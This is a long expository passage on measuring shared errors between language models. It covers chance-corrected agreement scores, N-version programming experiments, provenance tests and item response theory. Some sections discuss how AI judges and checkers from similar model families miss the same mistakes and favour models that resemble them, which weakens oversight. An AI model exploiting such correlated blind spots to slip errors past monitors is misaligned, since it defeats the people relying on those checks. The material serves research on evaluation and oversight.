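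Choosing a checker from another model family may help less than expected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined 15 open models judging whether statements were true, using classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Two models that are often wrong will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated, so a checker's accuracy matters as well as its family.

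### Does agreement reveal a hidden link?

A developer who suspects copying or distillation has to rule out a different explanation, that the two models were developed separately. The comparison group is then unrelated models of similar accuracy and purpose. Accuracy matters because two models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate must agree on at least 90 percent of questions, while two that are each 60 percent accurate could agree on as few as 20 percent.

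Shared wrong answers are more revealing. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, which were about 3,000 questions, or 22 percent of a 14,042-question test. The average for all pairs on that test was 60 percent, and two closely related Llama models reached 97 percent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Coincidence is not a serious explanation for such close agreement, but we can't tell from the figure whether the cause was a licence, a common ancestor or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records.

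Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a formal test:

1. Send the suspected parent and child the same random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation such as "To be or not to".
2. Record how often the next word, or piece of a word, is the same.
3. Repeat this with a set of control models that are not ancestors of the child.
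4. Infer descent only if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does.

Poorly chosen controls can produce errors in both directions. If the suspects are specialised coding models and the controls are general ones, ordinary similarities between coding models will look like descent. If a control is derived from the suspected parent, it will agree with the child too, and a real link may go unnoticed. Siblings are therefore unsuitable controls for a developer looking for hidden descent, though they are the right comparison for a user whose checker is a sibling.

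On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive verdicts were correct, and the test detected 80 to 90 percent of the real links. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of 531 models were derived from others. Where derivation is rarer, a larger share of the test's positive verdicts would be false.

A dispute in South Korea shows what happens without controls. On January 1, 2026, Seokhyun Ko, head of Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage disclosed its training records at a public session on January 2, and Ko apologised on January 3.

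Ko's evidence was that certain scaling weights in the two models had a cosine similarity of up to 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later supplied the missing comparison with an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi, which also scored about 0.99 against both. These weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, so almost any two models will score highly. The coincidence probability was close to 1, so the likelihood ratio was too.

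Sionic AI then subtracted each model's average and compared what remained. The correlation was 0.01 between Solar and GLM, about the same as for unrelated pairs, and nearly 1 between GLM and a known derivative. This is evidence against derivation, but a single derived pair doesn't show how low the correlation can fall after heavy retraining. Sionic AI itself says these weights can't settle the question. Upstage's training records were better evidence because they documented how the company made Solar.

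### How often will deployed systems fail together?

For a regulator or a hospital, the cause of a joint failure doesn't change the harm. Suppose a hospital uses two sibling models to look for dangerous drug combinations. Each misses 5 percent of them, including 4.5 percent that both miss. If that overlap is normal for siblings, subtracting the sibling baseline leaves no excess. But both models still miss 45 of every 1,000 dangerous combinations, compared with 2.5 if their errors were independent.

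The raw rate of 45 in 1,000 is the one to plan for. A comparison is useful when the hospital considers a replacement. If an unrelated model would miss only 20 in 1,000 jointly with the existing one, the hospital would catch another 25 by switching.

Joint failures remain common even in large and varied groups. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models used as judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500. All of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 percent. Correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3 percent, so even a careful study of pairs can underestimate the risk to the whole group.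 The 5.2 percent comes from 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

When several models reject the same applicant, they may all be right. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent. But all the firms were filling the same job, and some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it. The 20 percent figure shows how concentrated rejection can become, but the rate of wrongful exclusion is presumably lower.

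### Where the analogy fails

Ammunition makers stamp a lot number on each box, but developers often keep a model's lineage secret. The traits that outsiders can observe are a limited substitute. Kim and colleagues used traits such as developer and accuracy to predict how similar two models' errors would be. Across three datasets, these traits left between 38 and 66 percent of the variation unexplained.

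Also, unlike a bullet's fixed composition, a model's failures depend on the question. The coincidence rate for two models therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the models, and a rate measured on competition mathematics may be badly wrong for law. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false statements both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, depending on the model pair and dataset.

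Two bullets from one pot keep their common composition, but further training can make related models less alike. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining may erase the similarities their test relies on. Models without a common ancestor can also become more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. If available, a measured rate of how often two models make the same errors on the relevant kind of question is a better guide than whether they belong to the same family.

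Finally, a bullet has no correct composition, so a match always has to be explained by shared origin or chance. Models, however, should agree on true answers, and that agreement is harmless. Telling it apart from shared error normally requires an answer key, which users rarely have when they most need a check.

Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute. They asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which statement is true. For typical pairs of models on three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the statements both accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that 2 to 11 percent were. The models answered without reasoning first, so current systems may do better. The check misses every case in which both models accept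 the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

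## Measuring agreement between two models against a baseline

With an answer key, researchers can count how often two models make the same mistake. They compare this count with several baselines, which differ in how much agreement would be expected by chance. An invented test shows how much these baselines differ. It has 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, and models A and B each get 70 percent right.

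| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 600 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 |

On 120 of the 200 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong answer, so their both-wrong agreement is 0.60.

The least demanding baseline assumes that when a model errs, it picks one of the wrong options at random. Two such models would pick the same wrong option on about a third of the 200 questions both got wrong, or about 67. The observed 120 matches are eight standard deviations above that. Kim and colleagues used this baseline for their leaderboards. The baseline takes the 200 shared failures as given and doesn't test whether that number is itself surprising.

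### Allowing for accuracy

If the errors of A and B were independent, both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the questions, or 90 instead of 200. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960 and originally measured agreement between human raters, turns this kind of comparison into a score:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that two raters agree as often as independent raters would, and 1 means that they always agree. A negative score means that they agree less often than expected by chance.

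Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to right and wrong answers and called the result error consistency. Two models agree, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For A and B, observed agreement is 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so κ = 0.22/0.42 = 0.52.

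Geirhos and his co-authors tested whether image-recognition networks work like human vision by comparing people and sixteen networks on the same altered pictures. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more alike than people's errors were. In two of the three, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero, which suggests that they used different strategies. High consistency would have been weaker evidence of a shared strategy, because different strategies can fail on the same pictures.

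Kappa also has an interpretation in terms of copying, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses to simulate pairs of classifiers. Suppose that two models have the same error rate p, and that on a share κ of the questions B copies A's result, right or wrong. On the rest it answers independently. Then

P(both wrong) = κp + (1 − κ)p²

With κ = 0.52 and p = 0.30, this formula gives 0.20, as in the invented test. Balding and Nichols used the same formula, with θ in place of κ, for two people who may have inherited the same allele. Estimates of κ are imprecise on short tests. Even with 400 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide.

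Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gave, so it counts the 80 questions on which A and B made different mistakes as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that doesn't, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. On a test where every question has k options:

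- Observed agreement is the average, over all questions, of Σ P_A(option) × P_B(option), where the sum runs over the options.
- Expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1), where a and b are now the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer.
- CAPA is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), as for kappa.

If we know only the chosen answers, we assign each a probability of 1. A and B then give the same answer on 600 + 120 questions, so observed agreement is 0.72. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and CAPA is 0.20/0.48 = 0.42.

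Using probabilities helps when two models are nearly undecided between the same two options and happen to choose different ones. But the formula treats the models' answers as separate random draws, so an uncertain model can appear dissimilar to an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly among the wrong answers. Its observed and expected agreement with the copy are both 0.41, so CAPA is zero.

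Goel and colleagues used CAPA to argue that more capable models make more similar mistakes. CAPA treats accuracy and random choice among wrong options as sources of chance agreement. Neither CAPA nor error consistency adjusts for some questions being harder than others, so both scores rise if two unrelated models get the hard questions wrong.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

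Of all the programmers who might have done the job, a share θ(x) would write a program that fails on input x. This share measures how difficult x is.

1. A randomly chosen program fails on x with probability θ(x). Its overall failure rate p is the average of θ over all inputs.
2. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one doesn't affect the choice of the other.
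3. The probability that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ².
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the average of θ² is p² + Var(θ).

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose each program fails with probability 0.55 on 10 percent of inputs and 0.05 on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.10, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.01. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325, more than three times as high, even though no program was copied from another.

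The same reasoning can account for all the shared failures of A and B. Suppose that 90 percent of comparable models miss each question in one quarter of the test, and 10 percent miss each of the other questions. The average error rate is then 30 percent, and two unrelated models would both be wrong on 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 21 percent of the questions, or 210, slightly more than the 200 observed. For two models with the same error rate, kappa under this explanation is Var(θ)/[p(1 − p)]. A kappa of 0.52 may therefore mean that B copies A about half the time, or that the models are unrelated and the test mixes easy and hard questions.

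Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population of programmers. If the programs come from two populations that find different inputs difficult, the same derivation gives a joint failure rate of p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂), and the covariance can be negative. In the example above, if each population had difficulty with a different 10 percent of inputs, with no overlap, the joint failure rate would be 0.0075, which is lower than the rate under independence. So a checking model should preferably have different weaknesses from the model it checks.

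### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

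Knight and Leveson required every program to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each program so that a common set wouldn't filter out shared faults. They then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs failed independently, we would expect about 127 cases with two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

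Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their own rates, the expected overlap would be 0.3 cases. But error consistency for this pair is only 0.51, because program 20 also failed on 613 cases that program 8 got right. For pairs with unequal error rates, Gorbett and colleagues divide the correlation between the errors by the highest value that the two rates allow, which gives this pair a score of 1.

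Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification.

Knight and Leveson's independence model assumed that a program is equally likely to fail on every case. Their experiment therefore refuted the combination of independence and constant difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that when difficulty varies between cases, programs can fail together more often than this model predicts, even if the programmers have no contact. From the published counts, an average pair failed together on about 13 of the million cases, while their individual failure rates predict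 about 0.4. For varying difficulty to explain this gap, its standard deviation would have to be about five times the average failure rate. That is plausible if a few borderline inputs cause many programs to fail. Knight and Leveson also suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's study for years. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students blamed its results on casual classroom programming, too little testing and a small task, and said that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their critics had never tested their own programs for statistical independence. A NASA study had tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected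 independence. Even if a better process would remove many faults, the remaining failures would not necessarily be more independent. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that two failing programs mislead a voting system only if they give similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce a result has also failed. If a person can step in when AI models A and B disagree, the dangerous failures are their 120 matching errors. Otherwise, all 200 shared failures matter.

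Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

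These shared failures had little to do with which agent wrote the program. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65 percent) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55 percent). The small gap suggests that the task itself caused most of the overlap, although the agent is only a rough guide to lineage because one agent can run models from several developers.

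Even recent methods often begin by assuming constant difficulty. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimate the expected overlap between two programs as

F₁F₂ / T

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests that the programs fail and T is the total number of tests. For A and B this is 300 × 300/1,000 = 90, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the observed 200 is almost 17 standard deviations too high. That rules out chance at constant difficulty, but the mixture of easy and hard questions described above would produce just as high a score. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge the problem and analyse ordinary tests separately from edge cases. This removes the difference in difficulty between the two groups but not the differences within each group.

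### Wrong answers that attract every model

Difficulty can explain why A and B fail on the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answers. They may do so because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If the three wrong options attract shares q₁, q₂ and q₃ of the models that err, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match with probability

q₁² + q₂² + q₃²

With a 60/20/20 split, the agreement expected by chance is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, or 88 of the 200 questions. The observed 120 is still 4.6 standard deviations higher. A split of about 75/12.5/12.5 would explain nearly all of the observed agreement.

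An analyst has to calculate this sum for each question and then average the results. Suppose that on half the questions one wrong option attracts 90 percent of the errors, and on the other half the errors split evenly among all three. The average of the sums is 0.57. Averaging the shares before squaring them gives only 0.45, which would make unrelated models look linked. The result is lower because the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

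*FinExam-10K* (2026) found that, on 369 difficult questions from professional finance exams, a median of 92 percent of the models' wrong answers fell on the most popular wrong option. If models chose among wrong options at random, the median would be about 60 percent. This baseline is well above an even share of one half or one third because some option usually comes out ahead by luck. For example, if three models err at random among three wrong options, the leading option gets 63 percent of their answers on average. On 148 of the questions, every model that erred chose the same option. *FinExam-10K* cautions that this doesn't establish a common mechanism inside the models, because examiners design wrong options around plausible mistakes.

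Models may also choose certain answer letters more often than others, whatever the options say. In Ding's July 2026 audit, GPT-4.1 chose option D only about 15 percent of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Two models that rarely choose D will match more often on the remaining letters. Ding therefore used a permutation baseline to compare GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. The baseline keeps the letters that each model chose when it was wrong, reassigns them at random among the questions, and counts how often the two models match. Repeating this many times shows how much agreement these letter frequencies alone would produce.

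| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Baseline | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The excess over the baseline is large for all three models, but the p-values overstate the evidence. The permutation accounts for a general preference for a letter, but not for a wrong option that is especially tempting on a particular question. If wrong answers split 60/20/20 among the three wrong options on every question, two unrelated models would match on at least 10 of 15 questions about 7 percent of the time, and on at least 10 of 14 about 4 percent of the time. Science questions could easily be that uneven. The three comparisons also all use GPT-4.1 and mostly the same questions, so they aren't independent.

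Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement. All four models were marked wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one, the key gives B and every model answered D. If the models had agreed with one another on all six, and all six keys were wrong, the matches would fall to 4 of 9 for Haiku, 4 of 8 for Sonnet and 0 of 6 for Opus. This is the worst case, and Ding doesn't suggest it is true. But with so few questions, a few wrong keys could account for much of the result. Ding also took only ten answers per question from the Claude models, compared with 50 from GPT-4.1, and called the check exploratory.

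### Whose answers set the baseline

Analysts have to estimate the difficulty of a question and the appeal of a wrong option from other models' answers, so the estimates depend on which models they include.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, demonstrated this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question an easiness and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the simplest version,

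P(right answer) = Φ(discrimination × ability + easiness)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. After fitting these quantities, one subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the remainders for two models still rise and fall together, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

Jo and his co-authors applied this to 72 models on one test and 451 on another. Before the researchers accounted for question difficulty, almost all the models looked strongly correlated. With that adjustment, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Question difficulty may therefore explain most of the apparent similarity.

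They then fitted the same equation to OpenAI's models alone, and the correlations among those models almost disappeared. The correlations came back as the researchers added models from other developers. If every OpenAI model misses a question and no other models are in the data, the question looks hard. We can tell that the difficulty is peculiar to OpenAI's models only if a different kind of model answers the question correctly. The researchers write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists", and they found the same pattern with small programs trained to predict people's incomes.

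The popularity of wrong options raises the same problem. Suppose that A and B are siblings, and that when members of their family err, 75 percent choose one particular wrong option on each question, while the other two options get 12.5 percent each. Among unrelated models the split is 60/20/20. The expected number of matches on the 200 questions that both get wrong depends on who is in the pool:

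| Models used to estimate popularity | Estimated split | Expected matches | Excess of the observed 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siblings only | 75 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 119 | 1 |
| Half siblings, half unrelated | 67.5 / 16.25 / 16.25 | 102 | 18 |
| Unrelated only | 60 / 20 / 20 | 88 | 32 |

If the baseline is calculated from models in the same family, it already includes the agreement that comes from being related, so this family effect shows up only when the baseline leaves the family out. The same choice arises when deciding whether to compare bullets with others from Oswald's box or with the whole brand.

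An analyst looking for a hidden link should use models outside the suspected family to estimate how hard each question is and how popular each wrong option is. Keeping one model per family, like one bullet per source, reduces the family's influence on the baseline but doesn't remove it if the pool is small. The outside models should also be about as accurate as the models under test, since stronger models may choose subtler wrong options. Even then, outside models trained on the same web pages as A and B will share some errors with them, and the baseline will count those shared errors as chance agreement.

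Two other studies found family resemblance after allowing for part of this. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models and examined those that were not the most popular in their category. Models from the same family shared these answers more often than models from different families. The difference scored 6.01, compared with 2.66 in simulations that roughly preserved how popular each answer was. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the sample, the most similar model was a relative, compared with 43 in the simulations. Popularity accounted for a good part of the resemblance but not all of it.

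*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) applied a version of item response theory to 391 questions. After the researchers accounted for question difficulty and model ability, two pairs of related models, one Phi and one Llama, had the two highest remaining correlations among 276 pairs. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence.

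The most demanding baseline accounts for known lineage. Suppose everyone accepts that A and B come from the same base model, and the dispute is whether the developer of B also trained it on A's outputs. The right comparison is then other pairs of models from that base. If they typically reach a both-wrong agreement of 0.60, the 0.60 between A and B is no evidence that B was trained on A's outputs.

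No statistical rule determines how much a baseline should explain. Jo and his co-authors proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however correlated, there is a baseline complicated enough to make the models look independent. They recommend deciding beforehand which sources of agreement count as ordinary, and checking whether the conclusion survives under other reasonable choices. On the test with 451 models, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than the models' strengths in particular subjects. They took this as evidence of real dependence and chose not to add the clusters to the baseline. On the test with 72 models, they couldn't tell whether the models were nearly independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence.

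## What has been found about shared failures in related models

The choice of baseline matters less when a study compares pairs of related models with pairs of unrelated models on the same questions, because hard questions should affect both kinds of pair similarly.

In an early comparison of this kind, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, many with ten options. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice would produce, by a median of 13 standard deviations. A typical pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, and on that many questions 13 standard deviations is only about six percentage points.

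Bradley then grouped the models by how strongly their errors matched. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and Meta's smaller and larger Llama models formed two neighbouring clusters. The broadest split was between proprietary and open models. Related models made similar errors, but the clusters don't show why, since models from one company share data, methods and often weights, and may also be similar in accuracy.

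### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues tried to separate these causes statistically, using three data sets. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairings by hand. A model's error on a résumé was the difference between its rating and the human one.

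When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face, where random choice would give 13 percent, and 60 percent of the time on Helm. Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair adds to its agreement when the other traits stay the same. For the résumés, the outcome is the correlation between two models' errors, and accuracy means correlation with the human ratings.

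| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pair with no trait in common | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

The last row adds up three coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the two combined. The coefficients are 0.014, 0.013 and 0.023 on Hugging Face, 0.055, 0.054 and 0.026 on Helm, and 0.015, 0.028 and 0.043 on the résumés. The company effect for the résumés is not statistically significant.

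Among the open models on Hugging Face, a pair with the same company and architecture has a predicted agreement of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for a pair that shares neither. On Helm, a shared company adds only 2 points, while higher accuracy adds 14.

These coefficients probably understate the effect of shared weights, because two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights, and a company may train several models separately. The Helm pair with 97 percent agreement, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, is 37 points above the Helm average, while sharing a company generally adds only 2 points. Kim and colleagues think that Meta built the vision model on the related language model.

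Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have 99.87 percent agreement but no publicly stated link, so they count as unrelated. One such pair among 2,485 hardly changes the average, but if many apparently unrelated models have undisclosed common ancestors, the agreement figure for unrelated pairs is too high and the estimated effect of lineage is too low.

The regression also looks more precise than it is. Its standard errors appear to treat the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent, although each model is in 348 of them. The FBI's 1.7 million pairs of bullets had the same problem.

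### Why accurate models agree more

Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and similarity in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy. They then compared each model with the models from other developers in its group and averaged the scores on CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement. Leaving out models from the same developer excluded most pairs known to be related. Similarity still rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

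One possible explanation is that as models improve, they learn the same things from similar data and are left with the same gaps. The trend was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, so common methods at that stage may contribute. A preliminary check suggested that switching from transformers to another architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

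Wrong answer keys could produce the same trend without any convergence. Suppose that 3 percent of the keys on a ten-option test are wrong, and that two models' real mistakes are independent and random. If each model knows the true answer to 60 percent of the questions, the two will give the same answer on about 16 percent of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 90 percent, that figure rises to 65 percent, because on most of those questions both models are right and the key is wrong.

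Wrong answer keys probably explain little of what Goel and colleagues found, because their models were far from 90 percent accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 51 percent on the MMLU-Pro questions in a related experiment. In the invented example, CAPA is 0.03 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.20 at 90 percent. Wrong keys are therefore a much more serious problem for studies of current models, which get most questions on older tests right.

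In Bradley's data, all 37 models missed 160 of the MMLU-Pro questions. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. In six of these seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Agreement this close was rare. Across the 160 questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly from about 23 percent, which random choice would produce, to 100 percent. Bradley thought most of the answer keys were right.

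Similar mistakes also distort the marks that models give one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without seeing the answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent.

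A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept that mistake as correct, so favouritism may be the wrong word for this. Kim and colleagues describe this happening in their own data. Their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

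Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain the rise in similarity, and found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to have caused the trend, but it could still account for much of the overall level of agreement, as Jo and his co-authors found when they adjusted for it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used disagreement among people to measure ambiguity. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and it was still about 0.30 in the published figures for items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the correlation, though questions that are clear to people may still be hard for models.

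Models' errors also overlap on questions where the answer key is unlikely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues' tests included a set of simple, carefully checked statements, such as comparisons of two numbers. The correlation between two models' errors on these statements averaged 0.28 when the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no verdicts.

Some agreement between models comes from the format of a test. In an analysis of 24 models, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When the researcher rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the content. The pattern also depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and only a smaller excess remained when that model was removed.

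In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks, using a baseline that allows for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide. They then asked whether the way two models write predicted how far their agreement exceeded this baseline.

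To measure how alike two models' writing is, Tieman and Markou took responses to 100 open-ended prompts and ran each pair of responses through a compression program. Two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They subtracted the part of this similarity that would remain if the characters were in random order.

Among pairs of models with similar accuracy and responses equally close in meaning, those that wrote less alike made fewer identical mistakes. The average correlation was −0.22, or about −0.11 with a stronger measure of meaning. The relationship was weak but had some practical value. Groups of five models chosen to write differently from one another gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The method doesn't require knowing the models' lineage, so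 a buyer could use it even when developers disclose nothing.

### Newer models from the same and different families

Studies from 2026 confirm that models in the same family make more similar errors than models from different families, but the difference is usually small. Chen compared 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of easier tests, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

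The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* included two OpenAI models and two Meta models. Each pair had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). With only two same-family pairs, the gap of 0.05 is very uncertain. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, the gap was 0.11.

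Gorbett and colleagues tested whether their comparison of within-family and cross-family pairs was fair. Two of their five families contained only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the cross-family correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 within families. When they also required the two models in a pair to be similar in size, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though only 72 comparisons were left. Some of the higher correlation within families may therefore be due to similar size or accuracy.

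### Written answers, forecasts and agents

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because when dozens of models guess among four options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. When Chen asked the GPQA science questions without options, every model in the pool failed on the same 12.7 percent of them. A panel of five AI models graded these answers and may have made shared errors too. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, every model failed on the same 7.9 percent.

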